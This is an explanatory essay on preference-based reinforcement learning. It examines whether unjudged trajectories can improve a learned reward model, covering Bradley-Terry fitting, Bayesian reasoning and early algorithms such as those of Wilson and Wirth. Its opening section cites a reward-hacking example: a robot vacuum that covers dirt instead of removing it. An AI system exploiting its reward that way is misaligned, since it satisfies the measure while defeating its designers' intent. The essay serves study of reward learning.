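# Using trajectories that no human has judged to train a reward model

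## What a trajectory without a label can tell a reward model

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the step was. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A reward function computes the reward, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward once its camera registers no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up instead of removing it.

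Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces a handwritten reward function with a reward model, a function that scores states and actions and is learned from human comparisons. The sequence of states and actions that a policy produces is called a trajectory, and a short piece of it is a segment. A person compares two segments and says which is better. The algorithm fits the reward model to these answers, then trains the policy on the model's scores. For a language model, the person compares responses to a prompt instead of segments.

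Trajectories are much easier to collect than human judgments of them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The unjudged trajectories clearly have some use in training the policy, but whether they can also improve the reward model is much less obvious and depends on what one assumes.

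### The loop

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the procedure into four phases that repeat. First, the current policy, which starts out random, acts in the environment, and the algorithm stores the resulting segments without rewards. The algorithm then picks some pairs of segments, called queries, and asks a person (or, in many experiments, a program that answers from the task's true reward) to judge them. Next, it fits the reward model to all the answers so far. Finally, it trains the policy to earn more of the predicted reward.

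Christiano and colleagues ran these processes in parallel. Their clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds, so an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. To choose queries, they trained several reward models, each on a different random resample of the answers. They then drew many candidate pairs of clips and sent contractors the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They call this a crude approximation to uncertainty, and in some tasks it made performance worse.

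The fitting step rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. If $\hat r$ is the reward model and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two segments, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. Only the difference between the two totals matters. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts who will win. A side effect is that adding the same constant to every step's reward changes no prediction between segments of equal length, so they rescale the model's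 output before the policy trains on it.

The algorithm then adjusts $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model for giving low probability to the answers people gave:

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, y)} \left[\, y \log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y) \log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \right]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first segment, 0 if they chose the second, and 0.5 for a tie. If the model gives the first segment a 0.73 probability of being chosen, the penalty is about 0.31 when the person chooses it and 1.31 when they choose the second. Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that the person could not compare and assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents the same formula and loss as the standard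 framework.

That loss sums only over pairs that a person has labeled, so it does not include unqueried trajectories, which no person has judged.

### Where an unqueried trajectory can go

The most common use of unjudged trajectories is to train the policy. Once a reward model exists, it can score any trajectory, judged or not, and the policy can learn from the scores. Wirth and colleagues point out that a main attraction of learning a reward model, which they call a utility function, is that it can evaluate new trajectories without asking the expert again.

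A trajectory also records how the environment responded to each action. Wirth and colleagues observe that it therefore carries information about the dynamics even if no query ever includes it. An agent can use that information to predict the consequences of its actions and plan ahead. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) describes a method that does this and fits its reward predictor to preference labels alone.

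Better planning and more policy training both use the reward model without changing it. If the model wrongly scores a robot's limp above its walk, a better planner will make the robot limp more efficiently. Only a change to the reward model's parameters can correct the score, and it is far from clear that an unlabeled trajectory contains anything that could justify such a change.

Unqueried trajectories influence the reward model indirectly, by affecting which queries are chosen. When Christiano and colleagues scanned a large pool of candidate pairs for disagreement, the pool affected which pairs people compared, and so which labels the reward model received. But the reward model still learned only from people's answers, and a larger pool without further questions would have taught it nothing.

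### Why the unlabelled part cancels

A short piece of probability theory makes the pessimistic case. Write $\tau$ for a pair of segments and $y$ for the person's answer. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown reward, and $\phi$ for everything that determines which segments come about, namely the policy and the environment's dynamics. The probability of seeing both the pair and the answer splits into two factors:

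$$p(\tau, y \mid \theta, \phi) = p(\tau \mid \phi)\; p(y \mid \tau, \theta)$$

The first factor, $p(\tau \mid \phi)$, does not depend on the reward. A robot's joints obey the same physics regardless of what the person watching likes. An unqueried pair has no answer, so we sum the second factor over all possible answers, which gives 1. This leaves only the first factor, which has the same value under every reward hypothesis.

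Bayes' rule then gives the belief about the reward after all the data are in:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{\text{queried pairs}} p(y_i \mid \tau_i, \theta)$$

In their survey, Wirth and colleagues write the posterior over reward parameters as a prior multiplied by one likelihood for each stated preference.

Take a robot arm that carries a cup of water to a table. Under hypothesis A the person cares about speed, and under hypothesis B about not spilling, and at the start each has a probability of one half. The person compares two clips and picks the faster one. Suppose that answer has probability 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B. The posterior for A is

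$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The arm records a thousand more clips, and nobody watches them. Each clip has some probability $q$ of occurring, given the motors and the policy, and $q$ is the same under A as under B. In Bayes' rule, $q$ multiplies the numerator and both terms of the denominator, so it cancels, and the posterior after a thousand clips is still 2/3. One more answer with the same likelihoods would raise it to 4/5.

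*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) reaches the same result by reasoning about cause and effect. The paper studies semi-supervised learning, which trains a predictor on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It assumes that when an input $X$ causes an output $Y$, the mechanism that produces $Y$ from $X$ is independent of the distribution of $X$. More unlabelled inputs then improve the estimate of $P(X)$, but $P(X)$ contains no information about $P(Y \mid X)$, so semi-supervised learning is "pointless". Preference labels seem to fit this description well, because the person watches the clip before answering and the clip causes the answer.

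Unlabelled inputs can help when the label causes the input. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, a person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image. The images fall into groups because the intentions do, so unlabelled images can reveal the groups. They tested the contrast between the two causal directions on other researchers' published results. In one set of regression problems, a semi-supervised method reduced the error on all seven datasets where the target caused some of the inputs (p = 0.0156), but usually made little difference on the nine where the inputs caused the target (p = 0.6523). Two collections of classification problems showed a similar pattern, though only one dataset in the first and three in the second had inputs that caused the target. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted the datasets by their own judgement and call the analysis preliminary, so the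 evidence is suggestive at best. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) both repeat the theoretical point, and *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) starts from the same premise.

The cancellation requires $\theta$ and $\phi$ to be independent before any data arrive, and designers can accidentally break this independence. Christiano and colleagues modified their simulated robotics tasks so that the environment would not encode information about the task. For instance, if a simulator ended every episode when a robot fell over, the length of an unjudged trajectory would give some evidence of what the designer wanted.

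### Trajectories that come from the learned reward

A natural objection is that later trajectories are better than early ones. By the end of training the arm moves quickly and smoothly, and surely that reflects something about the person's wishes. It does, but the reward model has already had it. The answers shaped the reward model, the reward model shaped the policy, and the policy, together with the dynamics and some random noise, produced the trajectories. Once the answers $D$ are known, the true reward has no further route into the new behaviour:

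$$p(\tau \mid D, \theta) = p(\tau \mid D)$$

so the posterior given $D$ and $\tau$ equals the posterior given $D$ alone. Treating the improved behaviour as fresh evidence would count the same answers twice. If the first few answers happened to mislead the reward model, the policy would faithfully act out the mistake, and its trajectories would look like confirmation.

An expert's demonstrations also lack a preference label, but the expert acts on the true reward, so $p(\tau \mid \theta)$ does depend on $\theta$. In the causal language of Schölkopf and colleagues, the expert's goal is the cause and the trajectory is its effect, as with the handwritten 7. Suppose an expert moves the cup in a way that has probability 0.3 if the goal is speed and 0.1 if the goal is avoiding spills. That one unlabelled trajectory raises the belief in A from 2/3 to 6/7.

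Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from expert behaviour. Wirth and colleagues explain that a demonstration implies a preference, because one can assume that the expert prefers the demonstrated sequence to every other. Some methods soften this assumption to allow for imperfect experts. However, some behaviour is hard for a person to demonstrate (Christiano and colleagues mention robots with many joints and very non-human bodies), and an algorithm that has only demonstrations cannot get feedback on anything the expert did not do.

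The trajectories in a fixed dataset may come from several sources. Any that came from people or controllers already pursuing the task carry information about the reward, but one has to know or assume which ones they are.

### What an added assumption does

Methods that update the reward model with unqueried trajectories avoid the cancellation by tying the reward to the trajectories before any label arrives. In effect, they replace the prior $p(\theta)$ with one that depends on what the agent has visited. Most of these methods rely on one or more of three assumptions.

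One assumption is that a person's preference between two segments stays the same when the segments change slightly. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) crops a shorter stretch out of each segment in a pair and keeps the original label, on the grounds that a person would probably judge slightly shifted or resized clips the same way. This is plausible for a steady gait, but less so when the preference depends on a single moment, such as a dropped object, that the crop leaves out.

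Another assumption is that the reward model's confident predictions are mostly right, which would justify training on pseudo-labels, the preferences the model itself has predicted. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn that using all the pseudo-labels would leave the final model performing identically to the initial one, and they keep only those above a confidence threshold. The threshold adds no evidence about the person. It helps to the extent that more confident predictions are more accurate, which can be checked only against real labels.

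The third is that reward follows the structure of the dynamics, for example that states a step or two apart deserve similar rewards. Schölkopf and colleagues list the equivalent assumptions in ordinary classification: points in the same cluster share a label, the boundary between labels runs through regions with few points, and the predicted value changes smoothly where data are dense. Each of these links $P(X)$ to $P(Y \mid X)$, a link the factorisation lacks.

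In the cup example, a designer who assumes smooth rewards can learn something from the thousand unwatched clips, but it may be wrong. Under hypothesis B, the reward drops sharply between two neighbouring states, the cup just upright and the cup just tipped past the rim. The clips show the arm passing between those states in a single step. If rewards are assumed to be smooth, this counts against B, and the belief in A will rise above 2/3. If the person does care about spills, the unlabelled data have made the reward model worse, and more of them will not fix it.

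In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) studied how much unlabelled data could help without such assumptions. They gave the learner the best possible case, perfect knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, and asked how many labels it still needs. In their cleanest result, the learner must find a threshold on a line, with positive labels to its left and negative labels to its right. To reach an error below $\varepsilon$ with a failure probability of at most $\delta$, a learner that uses labels alone needs at most $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ of them, and a learner that knows the distribution needs roughly half as many. For an error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, their bounds are about 300 labels and about 185 (the gap approaches a factor of two as $\delta$ shrinks). They prove that the gain stays within a constant factor for a few simple classes of problem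 on the line, and conjecture that this holds in general.

This modest gain is consistent with the cancellation argument, because the learner knows no more about the labels than before. Several thresholds fit the same labels, and knowing the distribution lets the learner pick the one in the middle, measured by probability, where a mistake does the least harm. A reward model faces a similar choice, because a network fitted to limited data cannot be equally accurate everywhere. Schölkopf and colleagues make a related point, that a predictor may need refitting when the inputs shift, even if the true relation between input and output stays the same. OCRM uses importance weights to reweight old labels towards the responses that now matter. The weights influence where the model is most accurate, but they add no information about how a person would judge the new responses.

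Ben-David and colleagues also showed that assuming the data form clusters with one label each can mislead a learner even when the assumption is broadly true. In one of their examples, the two labels come from two bell curves of different widths. The sparsest point between the curves is not the best place to divide them, and a learner that puts its boundary there makes about a quarter more mistakes than necessary. In a more extreme example, it makes twice as many as necessary.

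Other theorists are more optimistic. Singh (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, identifies large classes of problems in which semi-supervised learning significantly outperforms supervised learning with finite samples. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* challenges the belief that unlabelled data can only marginally reduce the number of labels needed unless the labels are somehow compatible with the distribution of inputs. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, write that the conditions under which unlabelled data helps are not fully understood. This dispute is about classification in general, and it leaves room for larger gains than the threshold example allows. A designer of reward models still has reason to ask what links the unlabelled trajectories to the person's preferences.

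### Bias and variance

That choice affects two kinds of error, variance and bias. If the whole experiment were repeated many times with fresh queries and answers, the fitted reward model would come out differently each time. Variance is the spread between these models, and bias is any gap between their average and the person's real preferences. Variance is high when there are few labels, and adding labels reduces it. Wrong assumptions cause bias, which extra unlabelled data cannot remove and may entrench.

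A false assumption can improve an estimate when labels are few and worsen it when there are many. Suppose a person prefers one kind of segment to another 70% of the time, and the algorithm has to estimate that share. With 10 labels, the observed share is typically off by about 0.145. If the algorithm averages the observed share with an assumed share of 0.9, the estimate centres on 0.8, which is wrong, but it varies only half as much, and the typical error falls to about 0.123. With 100 labels, the typical error is about 0.046 for the observed share alone and about 0.103 for the averaged estimate. The two methods are equally accurate at about 16 labels. If the assumed share had been the correct 0.7, averaging it in would have helped at any number of labels.

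## Two early algorithms with opposite rules: Wilson et al. (2012) and Wirth et al. (2016)

Two early algorithms make no assumption linking unjudged trajectories to the expert's preferences, but they treat those trajectories in opposite ways. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, simulate many trajectories, show the expert a few and discard the rest. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, store every step the agent takes and use all of them whenever they retrain the policy. Neither algorithm has a deep reward model, so we can state exactly where each trajectory enters the calculation.

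### A posterior over policies

Wilson et al. (2012) assume that the expert has a target policy in mind, and they infer that policy without a reward model. Each query shows the expert two short trajectories that start in the same state, and the expert picks the one that looks more like the target behaviour. The method treats each answer as evidence about which policy the expert has in mind. They chose short trajectories because these are easier to judge than complete attempts at the task.

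To turn an answer into evidence, they need a distance between trajectories. They go through two trajectories step by step and add up the distances between the states and between the actions. For a candidate policy $\pi$ and a clip $\tau$, let $d(\tau, \pi)$ be the average distance between the clip and what $\pi$ would do from the same starting state. At the noise level they used in their experiments, the probability that the expert prefers the first clip is

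$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \pi) = \Phi\big(d(\tau_2, \pi) - d(\tau_1, \pi)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A policy that is equally far from both clips predicts a coin toss, and a policy much closer to the first clip predicts that the expert will choose it.

Suppose two candidate policies, A and B, start out equally likely. A's behaviour is an average distance of 1.0 from the first clip and 2.5 from the second, so under A the expert picks the first clip with probability $\Phi(1.5)$, about 0.93. B's distances are 2.0 and 1.5, so under B that probability is $\Phi(-0.5)$, about 0.31. If the expert picks the first clip, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to about 0.75.

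With a set $D$ of answered queries, the posterior over policies is

$$P(\pi \mid D) \propto P(\pi) \prod_{(\tau_1, \tau_2, y) \in D} \Phi(z)^{y}\,\big(1 - \Phi(z)\big)^{1-y}$$

where $z$ is the difference in distances, and $y$ is 1 if the expert chose the first clip and 0 if the second. The prior $P(\pi)$ is a normal distribution that penalises policies with large parameters. Every factor in the product needs a value of $y$. An unjudged pair has none, so it cancels as the unwatched clips did in the cup example, and A stays at 0.75 however many such pairs the algorithm generates.

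In Wilson et al. (2012), the cancellation also prevents an unjudged trajectory from affecting the final policy. The algorithm has no separate stage of policy training. It draws many policies from the posterior and keeps the most probable one, so a trajectory can affect the result only by changing the posterior. An algorithm with a reward model could still train its policy on an unjudged trajectory.

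Wilson et al. use simulated trajectories only to estimate the distance $d(\tau, \pi)$ and its gradient. The posterior has no simple closed form, so they sample from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo, a method that follows the gradient towards probable policies. The distance and its gradient depend on what $\pi$ would do on average, which they estimate by running $\pi$ repeatedly in a simulator. More runs make the distance estimate less noisy but add no information about the expert, and the algorithm doesn't use the runs again once it has the average.

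### Choosing one pair out of many

Most of the discarded trajectories come from the search for a good question. Wilson and colleagues propose two ways to search. One, query by disagreement, draws a starting state and two policies from the current posterior, runs both policies several times, and measures how far apart their trajectories are. If the average distance exceeds a threshold (about 1.64 at their noise level), the algorithm shows the expert a pair. Otherwise it tries another state, and if it runs out of attempts, it uses the pair that differed most. This also means the expert rarely has to compare two clips that look the same.

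Expected belief change is more selective. It generates a whole set of candidate pairs and, for each one, works out how far the posterior would move if the expert chose the first clip and how far if she chose the second. It then averages the two movements, weighted by how likely each answer currently seems:

$$H(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} P(y \mid \tau_1, \tau_2, D) \int \big|\, P(\pi \mid D) - P(\pi \mid D \cup \{(\tau_1, \tau_2, y)\}) \,\big|\, d\pi$$

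The expert sees the pair with the largest value. This takes about ten times as much computation as query by disagreement.

Wilson and colleagues tested both rules on four simulated control tasks: Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley; Cart-Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole; Acrobot, in which a two-link robot swings itself into a handstand; and a bicycle that must stay upright. Clips lasted 10 to 20 steps, except in the bicycle task, where they lasted 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding. The expert was a program that chose whichever clip was closer to the behaviour of a hand-designed, nearly optimal policy, with some random error.

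The learner found the target policy in all four tasks, even with randomly chosen queries, but the benefit of choosing queries carefully varied widely. In Mountain Car, the learner needed more than 500 random queries to match the result of 50 chosen by expected belief change. Careful selection also helped considerably in Cart-Pole. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to plateaus in the policy space, where different parameters produce nearly identical behaviour, which made random pairs hard to tell apart and later pairs similar to earlier ones. In Acrobot, the learner needed only 25 random queries, so better selection could save few. Selection also made little difference in the bicycle task, probably because every clip started close to balance, where a bad policy is easy to spot.

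So the unjudged simulations were useful in Mountain Car, even though none of them entered the posterior directly. But some of the saving must have another source, because the random baseline also ignored every earlier answer when it chose the next question. It drew its policies from the prior, while the two active rules drew theirs from the posterior.

The tests also favored the model because the program that answered the queries used the same distance that the learner assumed. A person who cares whether a cup tips at one moment does not judge a clip by distances added up over all its steps. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues object that defining a meaningful distance takes a lot of domain knowledge, and that the Euclidean distance is hard to use when the state has many dimensions.

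### A posterior over rewards

Wirth and colleagues wanted an algorithm that works without a simulator, because accurate models of a robot and its surroundings are often unavailable and hard to learn. Their 2016 algorithm repeatedly estimates the expert's reward function, improves the policy, collects new trajectories, and obtains a new preference.

For the first step they assume that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of features, $r(s) = w^\top x(s)$, where $x(s)$ is a list of numbers that describes the state and $w$ holds the weights to learn. Adding up the features along a trajectory, with later steps discounted slightly, gives a summary $X(\tau)$. For the $k$-th answer, the estimated reward of the preferred trajectory exceeds that of the rejected one by

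$$d_k = w^\top \big(X(\tau_k^{\text{preferred}}) - X(\tau_k^{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

With $n$ answers so far, the posterior over the weights is

$$P(w \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(w) \prod_{k=1}^{n} \left[ \frac{n-1}{n}\, \mathbf{1}[d_k > 0] + \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m d_k}} \right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[d_k > 0]$ is 1 if the weights agree with the answer and 0 otherwise, and $m$ sets the steepness of the second term. With ten answers, an answer that the weights get right contributes a factor between 0.95 and 1, and one they get wrong contributes a factor below 0.05. Agreeing with one more answer is therefore always worth more than agreeing with the others by a wider margin. The second term only breaks ties between weight vectors that agree with equally many answers.

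This product, too, leaves out unjudged trajectories, which have no $d_k$.

Wirth and colleagues sample from this posterior and then use either the most probable sample or the average of all samples. Sampling took 80 to 150 seconds each time. They also tried a faster approximation that picks weights between −1 and 1 to maximise the sum of the margins $d_k$, counting negative margins double. A standard solver found those weights in under a tenth of a second.

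The choice of query is much simpler than in Wilson's method. The current policy generates ten trajectories, and the algorithm picks the one with the highest expected reward under the latest estimate. The expert compares it with the best trajectory so far, and the preferred one is kept as the best. Each iteration uses one preference, except the first, which uses two on randomly chosen trajectories because no reward estimate exists yet. Wilson's method selects the pair whose comparison would teach the learner most, whereas this rule selects a trajectory the expert is likely to prefer and relies on the policy's randomness for exploration.

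### Where the other nine trajectories go

So the expert never sees about nine of the ten trajectories in each batch. The algorithm cuts these into transitions (a state, an action and the next state) and adds them to a growing store. After each update of the reward weights $w$, it recomputes the reward of every stored transition $i$ as $u_i = w^\top x(s_i)$.

The policy update needs a forecast of what each action leads to. The function $Q(s, a)$ estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and obeying the current policy afterwards. It should satisfy

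$$Q(s_i, a_i) \approx u_i + \gamma\, Q(s'_i, a'_i)$$

where $s'_i$ is the next state, $a'_i$ is an action that the current policy would take there, and $\gamma = 0.98$ is the discount factor. Because the algorithm draws $a'_i$ afresh from the current policy, it can use transitions that older policies produced. Wirth and colleagues write $Q$ as a weighted sum as well, $Q(s, a) = \beta^\top f(s, a)$, and find $\beta$ with least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which solves the approximate equations for all transitions at once. If we leave out the regularisation and the constant term that they add for stability, the solution is

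$$\beta = A^{-1} B\, w$$

$$A = \sum_i f(s_i, a_i)\big(f(s_i, a_i) - \gamma f(s'_i, a'_i)\big)^\top, \qquad B = \sum_i f(s_i, a_i)\, x(s_i)^\top$$

Both sums include every stored transition, judged or not. The matrices $A$ and $B$ record which features follow from which actions, and unjudged trajectories make that record more accurate. The unjudged transitions don't change the reward weights $w$, which come from the first step.

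In the bicycle task, for example, the algorithm collects 12,500 steps (25 iterations of ten 50-step trajectories) but only 26 preferences. Suppose that, after some of those preferences, the estimated reward is one point for each upright step. Staying upright forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.98), or 50 points. An unjudged run in which the rider leans too far and falls gives the algorithm good evidence that leaning that far forfeits those points, but no evidence about whether an upright step should earn one point. If the expert would rather see the bicycle reach a destination, more unjudged falls would not reveal that preference.

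The policy update itself uses relative entropy policy search (REPS). A policy that jumped straight to the actions with the highest $Q$ would rely heavily on an estimate that rests on few answers, and it would stop exploring. REPS raises the average $Q$ but limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another, between the old behaviour and the new. The solution gives each sampled state and action the weight

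$$\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\eta}\right)$$

where $V(s)$ is a baseline for the state, and the limit on the divergence determines $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 1, an action one point better than the baseline gets a weight of 2.7 and an action one point worse gets 0.37. With a stricter limit and an $\eta$ of 5, the weights are 1.22 and 0.82, and the policy barely moves. The algorithm then fits a new policy to the weighted samples, which come from runs of the current policy. The latest unjudged trajectories can thus influence the policy twice, once through $Q$ and once as samples, while the older ones act through $Q$ alone.

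An unjudged trajectory can, however, change which reward functions the model can represent. In the tasks with continuous states, the features $x(s)$ measure how close a state is to each of several hundred centres, and Wirth and colleagues take those centres from states the agent has visited, which can include states from unjudged trajectories. The weight on such a centre still depends on the prior and the answers. Wirth and colleagues also write in their introduction that data from interaction improve the estimate of the reward as well as the policy, but their likelihood supports this only indirectly, because a better policy produces better trajectories for the next comparison.

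Wirth and colleagues tested the algorithm on four tasks, with preferences computed from the true reward rather than given by a person. In a small grid world that Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) had used in *Programming by Feedback*, it outperformed their algorithm. It also learned the bicycle task and a pendulum swing-up over 40 iterations. The less computationally demanding approximation did well enough compared with full sampling that Wirth and colleagues doubt whether the bicycle task needs complex Bayesian methods. In Acrobot, the median score after 15 iterations was −211.3, against −385.2 for an earlier preference-based algorithm by two of the same authors. However, they ensured that every Acrobot run produced a usable preference within the first three iterations, since a random policy rarely reaches the goal.

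These results show that the whole algorithm works with very few preferences, but not how much of its success comes from the stored transitions, because no experiment ran it without the unjudged trajectories. Comparing the results with Wilson's would not settle this either. Both papers include Acrobot and a bicycle, but Wilson's expert compared 10-step clips of Acrobot, while the preferences in Wirth et al. came from episodes of up to 500 steps.

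### Rehearsing between questions

The work of Riad Akrour and his colleagues falls between the two. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes a method aimed at robot swarms, which are slow to simulate and whose individual robots differ too much for one simulator to fit them all. The robot shows an expert a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot fits a scoring function to the rankings. The robot then trains on its own before showing the next policy.

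The scoring function needs a description of what the robot did, and the designers wanted one that required no knowledge of the task. The robot groups its sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each trajectory by the fraction of time it spent in each. The score is a weighted sum of those fractions. New policies can produce new kinds of readings, which add clusters to the list. But a cluster that has not appeared in any trajectory the expert ranked gets a weight of zero, so unjudged runs can add clusters without showing whether they are good or bad. Because new discoveries would otherwise add nothing to a policy's score, Akrour and colleagues added a bonus for policies that differ from those the expert has already seen.

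During rehearsal, an evolutionary search creates seven random variations of the best policy so far, runs each of them, keeps any improvement and repeats. In a maze task this went on for ten generations, which makes 70 runs for each policy that the expert saw. On average, the robot reached the end of the maze after 39 demonstrations. When the expert judged every candidate and the robot had no scoring function to filter them, it took 140. In a second task, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close to each other, and the scoring function sped up learning by a factor of about ten. (The experiments did use a simulator, so that others could reproduce them.)

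*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) kept this scheme but replaced the bonus with a more principled rule. For each candidate trajectory, the algorithm fits one set of weights as if the expert had preferred it to the current best, and another as if she had not. It combines the two sets into an estimate of how good the better trajectory is likely to be once the expert has answered. The algorithm uses these imagined answers only to choose the next demonstration and then discards them, whereas pseudo-labels stay in the training data.

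The experiments compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment. In the cancer task, the policy sets a drug dose each month for a year to keep tumour size and toxicity low. Because the simulated patient responds partly at random, APRIL averaged its estimate for each candidate policy over 11 trajectories. APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rankings on both tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning needed two iterations for the cancer task and about seven for Mountain Car, but it started from an expert's demonstration, whereas APRIL received one bit of information per ranking.

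The 2011 and 2012 algorithms use an unjudged run to score a candidate policy and then don't reuse it. *Programming by Feedback* is closer to the later algorithm with the growing store. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues describes a version of *Programming by Feedback* that trains the policy on a large set of samples collected in advance, so a change in the estimated reward requires no new runs. The survey calls this unrealistic in many settings because somebody first has to collect enough samples.

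| Year | Algorithm | What the answers determine | What an unjudged trajectory does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Akrour and colleagues | Weights of a scoring function | Scores one candidate policy |
| 2012 | Akrour and colleagues | Weights of a scoring function | Scores one candidate as a possible demonstration |
| 2012 | Wilson and colleagues | Posterior over policies | Helps estimate distances and choose the next query |
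| 2014 | Akrour and colleagues | Estimated reward function | Trains the policy, if collected in advance |
| 2016 | Wirth and colleagues | Posterior over reward weights | Trains the policy in every later iteration |

### What a question costs

The survey compares these algorithms by the demands they place on the expert. Answering a query takes a person's time, while an agent can usually generate trajectories easily and mostly on its own, so an algorithm can generate many more trajectories than it asks about. Wirth and colleagues therefore criticise algorithms that have the expert judge every trajectory. They are also wary of algorithms that fully optimise the policy before each query, because the early estimates are poor and the agent may spend a long time optimising behaviour that one more answer would have ruled out. The 2012 algorithm of Wilson and colleagues, the 2016 algorithm and the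 first two by Akrour and colleagues avoid both problems by stopping optimisation early to query the expert.

In the maze experiment, the robot made about 2,730 runs, 70 for each of 39 demonstrations. When the expert judged everything, it took 140 runs and 140 judgements. Rehearsal therefore saved 101 judgements but required about 2,590 extra runs, so it was worthwhile there if a judgement takes more effort than about 26 runs. That is easily true in a fast simulator, but it may not be for a physical robot that someone has to carry back to the start of the maze each time. The survey mentions tasks in which trajectories take a lot of effort to produce, such as a robot arm learning to hand a bottle to a person.

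How much is lost by discarding a trajectory depends on whether a simulator is available. Wilson et al. assume a simulator that can start from any state the algorithm requests, so a discarded trajectory wastes only some computing time. Wirth et al. designed their algorithm for settings without a simulator, where the robot has to repeat a run for every trajectory discarded. Given these different assumptions, the two rules look less like a disagreement about the value of unjudged data.

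In the survey, Wirth and colleagues write that Wilson's algorithm "completely discards trajectories that are not used for preference queries", because it can learn only from trajectories that an expert has evaluated. They credit the 2016 algorithm and the first two by Akrour and colleagues with exploring more efficiently, since these can use unevaluated trajectories "for policy optimization". The equations of the 2016 algorithm support this claim about policy optimization, but not the stronger claim that unevaluated trajectories improve the reward estimate.

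Even the weaker claim rests mostly on how the algorithms work. Wirth, Akrour, Neumann and Fürnkranz wrote the survey, and between them they designed all the algorithms it credits with reuse. The survey cites no experiment that measures how much reuse helps. Such an experiment would run one algorithm twice with the same queries and answers, and let it keep the unjudged trajectories in only one of the runs.

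## Replay buffers: from Christiano et al. (2017) to PEBBLE, QPA and PoLiCER

The 2016 algorithm by Wirth and colleagues could keep every step because its reward and value estimates were weighted sums that it could quickly recompute. This is harder with deep networks because the policy learns slowly, over millions of steps, while the reward model keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by using each trajectory for a single policy update. Later algorithms went back to storing everything, which raised the new problem of choosing which stored trajectories to show a person.

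### One update per trajectory

Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents with A2C and their simulated robots with TRPO. Both are policy gradient methods, which run the current policy, score its steps, and make actions more likely if they were followed by more reward than expected. They estimate this adjustment by averaging over the current policy's behaviour, so they need trajectories from that policy and are called on-policy. In the Atari experiments, each update used 80 new steps, five from each of 16 copies of the game running in parallel.

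Christiano et al. (2017) preferred policy gradient methods because these cope well with a changing reward function. They score each step with a recent reward model and stop using it before the model changes much. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with shared code for preference-based methods, explicitly empties the store of experience before policy learning if the learning algorithm is on-policy.

Labelled pairs stay in use longer because the reward model trains on them repeatedly. On the robotics tasks, it trained on all the answers collected so far. On Atari, it trained on only the latest 3,000, because new answers can concern a new kind of behaviour and would otherwise carry little weight in a large collection. By the end of a run with 5,500 answers, the first 2,500 were therefore no longer used.

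Each Atari query compared two 25-step clips, so 5,500 queries covered at most 275,000 steps of a 50-million-step run, or about half a per cent. Discarding the rest cost little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run cost about $25 in computing and 5,000 labels about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already comparable, they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. On a physical robot, the discarded steps would cost far more than in a game emulator.

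### Asking all the questions at the start

Christiano et al. (2017) collected comparisons throughout training. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from a randomly initialised policy. They collected the rest at a decreasing rate, which had halved after two million frames. They wanted a good reward model early on, but also wanted to correct it as the agent reached new states.

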